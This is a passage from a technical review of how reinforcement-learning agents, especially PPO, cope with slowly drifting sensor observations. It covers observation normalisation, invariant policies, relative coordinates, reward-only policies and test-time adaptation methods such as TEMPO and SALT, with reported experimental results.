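Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a slowly moving solution. They assume that each good solution lies at the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped region of the loss. Suppose the bowl has a radius of 1. If the solution moves by 0.5, the old weights are still inside the bowl, and gradient descent leads to the new bottom. If it moves by 5 at once, the weights may end up in a different, worse bowl. Gradient descent can follow the solution over the same distance in ten moves of 0.5, provided that it reaches the new bottom after each one. Liu and Mou acknowledge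 that real loss functions may not have this shape.

The theorem covers some slow observation changes. If a network's first layer computes $Wx$, replacing $x$ with $Ax$ has the same effect on the loss as replacing $W$ with $WA$, which the proof allows if $A$ is close to the identity. A slow rotation of two readings consists of many such steps. Reversing the sign of one reading or swapping two readings can't be built from these steps, because matrices close to the identity have positive determinants and so do their products, while a reversal or a swap has determinant −1.

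All four tests are supervised, so they leave the main question about policy gradients open. A classifier is given the correct label for every example, even just after a change, but a PPO agent has no such labels. A small tracking error can also lead the agent into situations where it learns less. Interpolation would be hard to use as a remedy for a knocked camera, because it needs both old and new versions of the data, and an engineer who could produce both for every observation could simply restore the old one.

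### PPO under slow drift

Existing PPO experiments with slow drift change goals or physics rather than observations. In *Tracking Drift*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with five seeds under sudden and linear changes. They measured the total reward lost over the run, relative to a run without changes.

| Tasks | What changes | Loss with sudden change | Loss with linear drift |
|---|---|---|---|
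| Reaching a goal in two dimensions | Goal position | 16% | 11% |
| MuJoCo robots | Mass, friction and targets | 25% | 27% |
| Isaac Gym robots | Gravity, damping and task settings | 46% | 28% |

Only the first row clearly compares equal distances, since the goal moves by 0.5 either way. In MuJoCo, linear drift moves the mass factor from 0.7 to 1.3, a distance of 0.6, while sudden changes draw it at random from that range. Two random draws differ by 0.2 on average, so the linear drift may be the larger change. The results fit the idea that slow changes are easier, and so does PPO's success with slow reward reversal in Jelly Bean World, but neither experiment altered the observations.

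Wang and colleagues also derive a rule for how much an agent should explore while its task drifts. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on varied actions and $\xi$ the amount by which the best policy moves in one round. Their bound on the reward lost in that round contains

$$C_1\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\lambda.$$

The first term is the performance lost by tracking too slowly, and the second is the performance lost by acting too randomly. Their sum is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{C_1\xi/C_2}$, so the weight should double when the drift is four times as fast. The method estimates the drift from the critic's errors. It reduced PPO's performance loss under linear drift from 27 to 16 percent in MuJoCo and from 28 to 23 percent in Isaac Gym.

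It is unclear how much of this gain came from responding to drift. With the published settings, PPO's entropy weight reaches its upper limit of 0.1 whenever the averaged error exceeds 0.01. Unless the errors were very small, the weight may have stayed at that limit for much of training, which would amount to using a larger fixed entropy bonus.

A slow drift may also call for different remedies. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) varied the mass of simulated robots along a noisy sine wave. Methods that protect old knowledge, for example by penalising changes to important weights, beat methods that reset parts of the network. Continual backpropagation, which had helped PPO in Slippery Ant, generally did not improve on unmodified TD3. But a sine wave keeps returning to earlier masses, which favours agents that retain what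 they learned earlier. The paper reports that its own method also did well under non-periodic drift.

PPO did worse than that method even with more data, and Chua and colleagues conclude that clipping alone may not keep learning stable under gradual change. Their comparison doesn't include PPO on a robot of constant mass, so it can't separate the effect of drift from PPO's general performance on these tasks.

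Continued learning can still be much better than none. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, tests this on a pendulum whose dynamics change as it rusts. A fixed policy got worse over time, while an agent that kept learning with Sarsa(λ), a value-based method, stayed near the best possible performance.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that trains PPO while only the observations drift slowly, whether in sensor offset, gain or lighting. Wibowo and colleagues moved the agent's view in one sudden step. *NoRML* (2019) comes closer to sensor drift. It uses a version of Cart Pole whose sensor has an unknown offset of up to 10 degrees in either direction, but the offset is constant within each task, and the method learns in advance how to adapt to it. A policy trained on randomly varied offsets without such adaptation failed to solve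 the task.

Real sensors can combine both kinds of change. *Adaptive Drift Compensation for Soft Sensorized Finger Using Continual Learning* (Kushawaha, Pathan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the bending angle of a soft robotic finger from a strain sensor that drifted and also gained a new offset at every restart. A network fitted to one recording had a typical error of 1.7 degrees on that recording, but between 5.5 and 17.8 degrees on eight others. A network that kept adapting had errors of 2.1 to 3.6 degrees on those eight. The adapting network learned from the true bending angle, which cameras measured with markers, whereas a PPO agent has only rewards to learn from.

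### Running observation normalisation

Many PPO programs already contain a partial correction for drifting sensors. *Running observation normalisation* keeps a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$ for each input and gives the network

$$\tilde o_i = \frac{o_i - m_i}{s_i}.$$

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) lists observation normalization among the parts of the standard PPO program that the original PPO paper barely describes or omits. Researchers usually use it to put inputs with different units on a similar scale.

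Normalisation can make a large difference even with perfect sensors. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, found it crucial on every robot task tested except Hopper. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports that normalising observations and rewards had little effect on Ant but a dramatic effect on Humanoid. *Low-Switching Policy Gradient with Exploration via Online Sensitivity Sampling* (2023) reports that PPO-based exploration methods needed a few episodes on MountainCar with normalisation, compared with up to 10,000 in earlier work without it. None of these comparisons included sensor drift, so they don't show that normalisation helps PPO cope with a change in observations.

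How well it corrects an offset depends on how quickly its averages adjust. The common version averages over all samples since training began. Suppose an angle sensor slips by 3 degrees after 1,000,000 samples. After another 100,000 samples, the mean has absorbed

$$\frac{100{,}000}{1{,}100{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

of the offset, so the input is still wrong by about 2.73 degrees. Absorbing half takes 1,000,000 samples after the slip, and absorbing 90 percent takes 9,000,000.

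An exponential average gives older samples less weight. It updates the mean by $m \leftarrow (1-\eta)m + \eta o$, where $\eta$ is the update rate. When a sudden offset occurs, a share $(1-\eta)^n$ of it remains uncorrected after $n$ samples. Under a steady drift of $d$ per step, the average lags by about $d/\eta$, as the learner in the tracking model does. The table shows the remaining error for a total slip of 3 degrees.

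| Average | Sudden slip, 100,000 samples later | Sudden slip, 1,000,000 samples later | Slip spread over 1,000,000 samples, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 2.73° | 1.50° | 2.25° |
| Exponential, $\eta = 0.000001$ | 2.71° | 1.10° | 1.90° |
| Exponential, $\eta = 0.0001$ | Under 0.001° | Under 0.001° | 0.03° |

With the two slow averages, the gradual slip leaves a larger error at the end than the sudden one, because much of the offset is recent. Its worst error is still smaller than the 3 degrees that the sudden slip causes at first. The drift signal used by Wang and colleagues also reacts slowly, because it averages critic errors over the whole of training. If the errors doubled after a million updates, the unclipped entropy weight would rise by only about 4 percent over the next 100,000 updates.

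A sudden offset also distorts the scale. If the angle normally has a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, mixing old and new readings raises the all-time standard deviation to about 1.05 degrees after 100,000 samples. The network then receives real movements of the pole scaled down by 43 percent. Even after 9,000,000 samples, when the mean is nearly right, the standard deviation is still 1.08 degrees.

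These calculations assume that the true angle has the same average before and after the slip, but the agent's behaviour can break that assumption. If a policy tilts the real pole to keep the faulty reading near zero, the average reading barely changes and normalisation corrects nothing. The cart's drift to one side would reveal the fault, but normalisation averages each input separately, so it can't use that drift to correct the angle reading.

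A faster average can instead remove information the agent needs. In Cart Pole, an update rate of 0.01 gives most weight to the last 100 steps, or two seconds. If the cart stays to the right of the centre for much longer than that, its normalised position gradually becomes zero, and the agent cannot tell that it needs to move back. Changing averages alter the input even when the sensors are working properly, so they are a form of observation drift.

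*SimBa* (2024) notes that if a program normalises observations with running statistics before storing them in a replay buffer, the same observation can have different stored values depending on when the agent saw it. PPO discards its data after each batch, which limits the problem. In tests with soft actor-critic, agents performed slightly worse with statistics fixed early in training than with running statistics.

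Normalisation can magnify a small offset in an input that hardly varies. If a reading has a standard deviation of 0.001, an offset of 0.05 becomes 50 standard deviations. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes a related problem in a PPO program, which did not rescale constant inputs, so some were far larger than the other inputs. The team replaced the automatic normalisation with settings it chose by hand for every input. These avoid the problem but do not adjust when a sensor drifts.

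Even with perfect averages, normalisation can undo only changes that shift or stretch each input separately.

| Transformation | Effect once the averages have adjusted |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | Removed, if the true values keep the same average |
| Scaling by a positive factor | Removed, if the true values keep the same spread |
| Reversed sign | The normalised reading still has the wrong sign |
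| Shuffling | Each reading has a suitable scale but is in the wrong place |
| Rotation that mixes readings | The readings remain mixed |
| Random noise | The noise remains, and the useful signal becomes smaller |

A rotation can leave the mean and standard deviation of each reading unchanged. Suppose two unrelated readings both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-x_2, x_1)$. Both new readings still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so normalisation makes no correction, whether the rotation is gradual or sudden.

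## Policies that ignore or correct the change

Resets and regularisers help an agent relearn its task after a change. Two other strategies are meant to make relearning unnecessary. The first is to structure the policy so that the transformation cannot affect its actions. The second is to adjust a trained policy while it is in use, usually without a reward signal.

### What invariance means

A policy is *invariant* to a set of transformations if, for every observation $x$ and every transformation $g$ in the set,

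$$\pi(a \mid g(x)) = \pi(a \mid x).$$

Such a policy performs just as well when one of these transformations occurs, without having to detect it. But it must also treat alike all observations that the transformations turn into one another. In Cart Pole, a policy that is invariant to flipping all four signs must push right equally often whether the pole leans left or right. Those two situations need opposite pushes, so no such policy can balance the pole. A policy without memory that is invariant to every offset in the angle reading cannot use that reading at all.

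Invariance is harmless only in some tasks. Ignoring colour does no harm in a game where only positions matter. In Jelly Bean World, however, a colour-blind agent would collect red and green items alike, and its rewards would average zero because the two are equally common.

### Training on randomly transformed inputs

*Data augmentation* is the simplest way to make a policy roughly invariant. The program draws a transformation $g$ at random from a distribution $D$, for each episode or each step, and the agent learns to maximise its average return:

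$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\big[J_g(\theta)\big].$$

This works well if one policy suits every $g$. If not, the agent learns a compromise or does badly in the rarer cases. In the one-weight Cart Pole example, true and reversed sensors gave updates of +0.05 and −0.05. If a share $p$ of the samples come from reversed sensors, the average update is $0.05(1-2p)$. At $p = 0.1$ it is 0.04, so the agent learns the ordinary policy and fails whenever the sensor is reversed. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero, so the agent learns nothing.

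PPO is also sensitive to when the program transforms observations. Transforming each observation before the agent acts keeps the data consistent. If the program instead stores the original and transforms a copy during the update, the probability ratio compares action probabilities computed from two different inputs. Suppose the policy gave an action probability 0.5 on the original image but gives it 0.3 on the copy. The ratio then starts at 0.6 instead of 1. With a clip range of 0.2, this sample has no gradient if its advantage is negative, even before the first update.

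Adding new camera viewpoints to the training data helped the imitation policies described earlier, though simply mixing them in lowered success with the original camera. Training with noise has a similar drawback. A constant fault whose size varies from robot to robot is harder to handle, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*. They studied two faults in robot arms trained on human demonstrations. An *actuation bias* shifts every movement by a constant amount, which changes the dynamics. A *joint encoder offset* shifts both the joint readings and the movements.

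The original policy succeeded in an average of 88.8 percent of trials across four tasks. Its success rate fell to 7.5 percent with an actuation bias and 5.0 percent with an encoder offset, even though each robot had up to six attempts. Further training on data from shifted robots raised these rates to only 10.0 and 15.0 percent. The same image can require a different command on each robot, so a policy that receives only the current observation cannot choose the correct command for every robot.

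### Networks that ignore input order

A network can also be invariant to the order of its inputs by construction, for example if it applies the same function to every input and averages the results. *Attention*, the central operation of a Transformer, generalises this by taking a weighted average whose weights depend on the inputs' contents, not their positions.

Ignoring order creates a problem when each number's meaning depends on its position. The two-weight policy from earlier pushes right for (0.10, −0.06) and left for (−0.06, 0.10). A network that ignores order must give the same output for both, so it needs another way to identify which number is the angle.

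Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, used memory to handle reordered inputs. Each input passes through a copy of the same small recurrent network, which also receives the agent's last action. One reading may consistently rise after a push to the right while another falls, so each copy can use these responses to identify its input. Attention then combines the copies' outputs. The agents kept working when the input order changed several times within an episode, a change that affects only the observations. Tang and Ha trained them with evolution strategies or imitation, so the results do not show that PPO would find such policies as easily.

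An agent does not need to infer the change if its inputs carry their own labels. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave PPO agents a list of the objects in an Atari game, each with its type, position and velocity. When they reordered the list, a Transformer that was given no information about list order lost none of its score, while an ordinary network with a fixed slot for each object lost 85 to 93 percent.

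### Coordinates relative to an anchor

Derstroff and colleagues also changed how the agent receives positions. Instead of giving an object's place on the screen, they subtract the position of an *anchor*, usually the character that the agent controls:

$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}.$$

In the game Asterix, suppose the player stands at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (1, 5). The difference between their positions is (0, 5). It is also (0, 5) on another platform, with the player at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9), so an agent that acts on the difference has to learn its response only once. If a fault adds the same offset to every position, the offset cancels. If the object that positions are measured from has a heading, rotating the differences into its frame also removes any rotation of the whole scene.

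The team trained on 13 games with five seeds per agent, then tested the fixed policies. In the table, a normal score of 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The scores and losses are averages over the middle half of the results. Some of the altered games move platforms, which changes the true state, so only the shifted screen and the reordered list are observation transformations.

| Network and input | Normal score | Loss with a shifted screen | Loss with a reordered list | Loss in altered games |
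|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, pixels | 0.69 | 88% | Not applicable | 7% |
| Fixed slots, absolute positions | 0.62 | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Fixed slots, relative positions | 0.77 | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 50% | About 0 | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | 1% | About 0 | 4% |

The small losses with a shifted screen are chance variation, because the relative input is identical before and after the shift. The test confirms that relative coordinates cancel the shift and shows how easily it disrupts the alternatives. The object positions came directly from the game's memory. With a real camera, a separate detector would first have to find the objects, and a change of colour or lighting could make it fail before any relative coordinates were computed.

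A poor choice of anchor removes most of the benefit. In *Tag*, a simulated game in which the agent chases a target among distractors, the Transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target, but only 0.7 with a distractor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark. With absolute positions it made 1.8. The landmark protects against a shifted screen exactly as well as the player does, so a perfectly invariant policy can still perform badly.

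Relative coordinates also discard the anchor's own position. An agent in Cart Pole that measured everything from the cart would not know how close the cart was to the end of the track, unless the ends were also listed as objects. Derstroff and colleagues report that most of their environments contain fixed objects that fill this role.

### Policies that read only rewards and actions

The most extreme way to make a policy invariant is to remove the observation altogether. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins et al., 2026) trains policies whose only inputs are past rewards and actions, so changes to the image cannot affect them. Those inputs can still guide the policy, because a rise in reward after a step to the right probably means the goal is to the right.

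A single reward usually isn't enough to identify the state. In the paper's version of Cart Pole, the reward depends mainly on the cosine of the pole's angle, which is the same whether the pole leans 5 degrees left or right. The policy has to push the cart and track whether the reward rises or falls, so it needs a memory. The method would fail in standard Cart Pole, where every step earns a reward of exactly 1, because the reward would carry no information about the angle.

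Byrd and colleagues trained a recurrent network with PPO, plus a penalty $(a_t - a_t^*)^2$ on the difference between its action $a_t$ and the action $a_t^*$ of an expert that sees the state. The network earned 95 percent as much reward as a policy that reads the state directly when moving a point to a goal, 66 percent as much on Cart Pole and 70 percent as much in a car-racing game. Changing the colours made no meaningful difference. For example, Cart Pole scores averaged 759 before the change and 755 after, over 50 trials. The racing policy also drove successfully when the view changed from flat overhead to three-dimensional.

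The reward-only policy performs worse as the state becomes more complex. In the point-moving task, it reached 98.7 percent of the best possible reward in one dimension but only 57.2 percent in six, while a policy with access to the state stayed above 99 percent. A single number per step gives the agent limited information, so it has to use some of its moves to find out where it is.

The method also needs a detailed reward after deployment. For the racing game, Byrd and colleagues had to replace the original sparse reward with one calculated from the car's position and heading. A robot that can calculate such a reward must already be able to locate itself.

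They also trained one network to estimate the reward and another to estimate the full state, using 100,000 labelled Cart Pole images. The reward-only policy scored 736 with estimated rewards and 836 with true ones. The ordinary policy scored 915 with true states but only 189 with estimated ones, about the same as random actions. A reward is evidently easier to estimate than a state. But the labelled images came from the new domain, so the engineer would need a source of correct rewards for at least a while after the change.

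Byrd and colleagues suggest using the reward-only policy as a temporary teacher. In the three-dimensional racing game, they used the teacher's actions to train a student that received images. The student came close to the best performance within 70,000 steps, much sooner than an agent that learned from scratch, and it no longer needs rewards to act.

### Agents that satisfy a symmetry by all doing the same thing

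An explicit penalty can also push a network towards symmetry, but a policy may keep the penalty low in a useless way. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) used PPO to train teams of simulated agents to spread out over landmarks. A Transformer received all the agents' observations and chose an action for each agent. The policy should be *equivariant* in this task, meaning that if two agents' observations swap places, their actions should swap too.

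The Transformer used labels for each agent and list position, so it was sensitive to order. Thakur and Singhal added the penalty

$$\lambda\, \lVert P^{-1} f(PX) - f(X) \rVert^2,$$

where $X$ holds the agents' inputs, $f$ gives the action scores, $P$ reorders the agents and $P^{-1}$ restores their order. If every agent always gets the same action scores, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero. The agents then have no way to divide the work.

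The table shows averages over three seeds for teams of three and results from a single seed for teams of four. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Agents | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Actions that change after reordering | Steps where all agents act alike | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 50% | 19% | −34.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 20% | 74% | −41.8 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 11% | 88% | −34.1 |
| 4 | None | 33% | 58% | −58.4 |
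| 4 | 0.0005 | 12% | 81% | −43.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0% | 100% | −28.0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% | −82.0 |

Stronger penalties made the agents less sensitive to order but more alike. In teams of four with a weight of 0.01 or more, every agent took the same single action at every step. The link with reward is much less clear. Thakur and Singhal credit the weight of 0.0005 with the best return for four agents, but their results show a higher return for the fully collapsed team at 0.01. With only one seed, the difference could easily be luck. The experiment shows that order tests alone can't detect collapse, but it doesn't show that collapse always lowers the return.

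### Learning from actions or from an old critic

The second strategy, test-time adaptation, updates a deployed policy using the observations it receives. This requires a training signal that is available without reward. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2021) gets this signal from an inverse model, which predicts the agent's actions, as in Reactive Exploration. The predictions can always be checked because the agent's own actions are on record.

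"Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment" trains one image encoder for both the policy and an inverse model, which predicts the action that led from one observation to the next. After deployment, the inverse model's error updates the encoder, while the policy's later layers stay fixed. Suppose the camera turns, so that the action "up" now seems to move the agent to the right. The inverse model predicts "right" when the agent took "up", and this error changes the encoder until the turned images produce features that fit "up" again. The tests mainly changed colours and backgrounds, and the base policies were trained with reinforcement learning and the inverse task together. Adaptation improved results in 31 of 36 environments.

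TEMPO instead uses the critic left over from training. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, freeze the critic and adjust the policy so that the critic rates its actions more highly. The basic version, QMAX, minimises

$$-\,Q(o, \pi_\theta(o)),$$

averaged over recent observations. TEMPO adds two refinements. Its critic predicts a range of possible returns with a probability for each, and TEMPO also rewards actions for which this prediction is spread out. That discourages the policy from chasing values of which the critic is wrongly certain. TEMPO also keeps the observations that the critic rates lowest in its memory, so that updates concentrate on situations where the robot is in trouble. It makes one update every 128 steps.

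All the tests changed the dynamics or the terrain, and none changed only the observations. The main policies were trained only on flat ground with Fast-TD3, an actor-critic method that learns from stored experience. On a simulated four-legged robot, the average reward was 25.6 in normal conditions and 12.7 with a 7.5-kilogram load on its body. QMAX raised the reward under load to 15.4. TEMPO raised it to 17.6, recovering about 38 percent of the loss. On rough ground with height differences of 10 centimetres, the reward rose from 7.0 to 9.0 with QMAX and to 11.5 with TEMPO. On a real robot with weights on two legs, TEMPO raised the average score from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150.

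Alfarra and colleagues also increased the severity steadily during a run. TEMPO recovered faster than QMAX after each increase and levelled off at a higher reward. They then removed the load, which had been on either the leg or the body, and froze the adapted weights. In both cases, TEMPO and QMAX immediately matched the original policy, so adaptation had caused no visible forgetting.

This is encouraging, but observation drift would be a harder test. A loaded robot and an unloaded one can often use similar actions for the same readings. TEMPO's learning rate is also only 0.000005, so 1,000 updates usually move a weight by no more than 0.005. But if a sensor's sign reversed, a memoryless policy that had fully adapted to the reversal would have to fail when the sensor recovered.

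The frozen critic would probably not help with such a reversal, because it receives the same false reading as the policy. If the pole leans right but the sensor shows a lean to the left, the critic gives the highest value to the push that suits a lean to the left. The policy already chooses that push, so TEMPO would not change it. A critic can guide the policy through an observation change only if the change harms the critic's value estimates less than the policy's choice of actions. PPO has a further limitation, because its critic estimates $V(o)$ and not $Q(o,a)$. Since the action does not appear in $V(o)$, its gradient gives no direction in which to change the action.

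### Learning from a plan made before the change

SALT gets its signal from the policy's own earlier plans. Many robot policies plan several actions at once but carry out only the first few before planning again. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the old plan as a target for the new one.

For example, the SmolVLA policy plans 50 actions and carries out 8. The remaining 42 cover the same future steps as the first 42 actions of the next plan. If the camera blurs between the two plans, the old plan was still made from a clear image. SALT trains the policy to produce those 42 actions from the blurred image. The policy then makes a new plan, and the actions it leaves unexecuted become the next training target.

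The old plan is a fairly good substitute for the missing clear image. At the moment of change, its median distance from the plan a clear image would have produced was 0.643, compared with 1.294 for a plan made from the disturbed image. But the timing has to match, since shifting the target by only four actions removed the whole benefit.

Lee and colleagues changed only the images, keeping the task and robot the same. The base policies are vision-language-action models trained on demonstrations. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, under fog and four kinds of blur, SALT raised SmolVLA's average success rate from 43.9 to 53.2 percent and GR00T N1.7's from 58.7 to 66.0 percent. In clear conditions, it changed success rates by at most one percentage point. On a real robot, SALT raised the average task-progress score from 0.49 to 0.61 across artificial blur and fog, a darkened room and a partly covered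 camera.

The timing of the disturbance largely determined whether SALT helped. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates.

| Disturbance | Fixed policy | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Starts suddenly and lasts | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Grows over eight planning steps and lasts | 37.6% | 46.0% |
| Starts suddenly and clears after eight planning steps | 57.2% | 64.9% |
| Present from the beginning | 32.5% | 32.9% |

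SALT needs at least one plan from a clear or nearly clear image. The gradual test provides this because its first images are almost undisturbed. But the test lasts only eight planning steps, so it does not represent a sensor that drifts over months.

SALT usually starts learning when a simple detector finds a large jump in visual features between successive images. With GR00T, the detector missed most episodes with motion blur or fog, and with SmolVLA, it also triggered in 26.5 percent of undisturbed episodes. A gradual change produces no clear jump, so Lee and colleagues let SALT learn at every planning step in the gradual and temporary tests. Each planning step then takes about 4.2 times as long as with the fixed policy.

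### Rewards and failed attempts as evidence

If some measure of success is available after deployment, an agent can use PPO itself to adapt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, have a separate trained model estimate from the images and the instruction how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The reward is the change in this estimate,

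$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

Liu and colleagues drop PPO's critic, because a single episode gives it too little data, and use the immediate reward as the advantage. The reward is the change in progress, so if progress rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the reward is 0.06 and the update makes that action more likely. A necessary step backwards, such as releasing a badly held object, gets a negative reward, so the update makes it less likely even if it leads to success later.

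The gains were modest. Some tests changed the visual input, and in some cases the scene itself, through changes to the table, textures and image noise. In these, the average success rate rose from 39.8 to 41.9 percent for OpenVLA and from 29.9 to 33.8 percent for Nora, another vision-language-action model. Other tests changed the true state by using new starting positions or moving objects mid-task. There, the rate rose from 36.4 to 39.8 percent for OpenVLA and from 14.0 to 16.1 percent for Nora. Both models had learned by supervised training. The progress estimate also uses camera images, so a fault that causes the policy to make errors may also distort its reward.

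Zhang and colleagues' own remedy keeps the weights fixed after deployment. During training, they introduce known shifts in the robot, record its failed attempts, and correct the human demonstrations for each shift. An added network learns to turn a failed attempt into a compact summary that adjusts the policy's commands. After deployment, the robot tries the task, the network summarises the attempt, and the robot tries again using that summary. Using one earlier attempt recovered 46 percent of the lost success under an actuation bias and 49 percent under an encoder offset. Combining the summaries of several attempts raised these figures to 80 and 84 percent.

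With an encoder offset, the joint readings look exactly as they did in training, because the reading and the movement are wrong by the same amount. Only the camera shows that the hand is in the wrong place. The method succeeds because its training included that kind of fault and someone resets the scene between attempts.

### What an engineer has to know in advance

To make a policy invariant, the engineer must choose a family of transformations before deployment. Test-time adaptation needs a signal that the change in observations leaves intact, so neither strategy handles an entirely unknown fault.

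| Method | Change tested | Training of the policy | What must hold | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-independent network | Observations | Evolution or imitation (Tang and Ha), PPO (Derstroff and colleagues) | Inputs reveal their meaning without their order | The policy confuses them |
| Relative coordinates | Observations, and altered games | PPO | The anchor is relevant and the detector works | Most of the benefit disappears |
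| Reward-only policy | Observations | PPO with an expert's guidance | Detailed rewards continue | The policy has nothing to act on |
| Inverse-model adaptation | Mainly observations | Reinforcement learning with an added task | Actions leave visible effects | Updates lose their meaning |
| TEMPO | Dynamics and terrain | Mainly Fast-TD3 | The old critic still judges well | Updates favour bad actions |
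| SALT | Observations | Demonstrations | A plan from before the change exists | Almost no gain |
| Estimated progress | Visual input and true state | Supervised training | The estimate survives the change | Updates reward the wrong actions |
| Failed attempts as context | Dynamics, or readings and movement together | Demonstrations | Training included that type of fault | The summary may correct the wrong thing |

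The two strategies also fail differently. An invariant policy with the wrong invariance performs badly from the start, so ordinary tests before deployment can reveal the mistake. One that lacks an invariance it needs behaves like any other fixed policy after a change. An adapting policy may pass every test before deployment but get worse later.

### How adaptation can make a policy worse

The simplest danger is that a policy reinforces its own mistakes. If it gives a wrong action probability 0.6 on a blurred image and then trains on its most likely action as if it were correct, each update raises that probability. Lee and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the policy learned from its current plan instead of the old one. Average success fell from 43.9 to 42.9 percent with SmolVLA and from 58.7 to 56.8 percent with GR00T. Under glass blur, GR00T's success fell from 40.0 to 32.5 percent.

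A frozen critic can fail too, because optimisation exploits its errors. If the critic wrongly gives one strange action a very high value, QMAX moves the policy towards that action. In a severe test with a loaded robot on rough ground, QMAX lowered the entropy of the critic's predictions, a measure of their spread, from 1.15 to 1.05, whereas TEMPO raised it to 1.41 and earned more reward. TEMPO reduces the danger but still relies on the critic being informative, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge.

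Adaptation can also harm a policy that already works well. Lee and colleagues compared SALT with ActMAD, which adjusts a network until the averages and spreads of its internal activations match those from normal images. With ActMAD, the learning rate that worked for SmolVLA made GR00T fail every undisturbed episode, so they had to use a rate a hundred times smaller for GR00T. SALT lowered GR00T's success under Gaussian blur from 87.0 to 81.0 percent on LIBERO's spatial tasks, where the fixed policy was already doing well.

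Limiting the updates contains such damage but also limits what the policy can learn. SALT changes only a set of scaling factors in a few layers, keeps each between about 0.86 and 1.16, and discards all changes at the end of every episode. Discarding them after every plan would be safer, but in one test this cut the success rate from 53.2 to 45.0 percent, barely above the fixed policy. Resetting between episodes is also a drawback if the camera stays blurred, because the next episode then begins without a clear image. This was the only schedule on which SALT gave almost no improvement.
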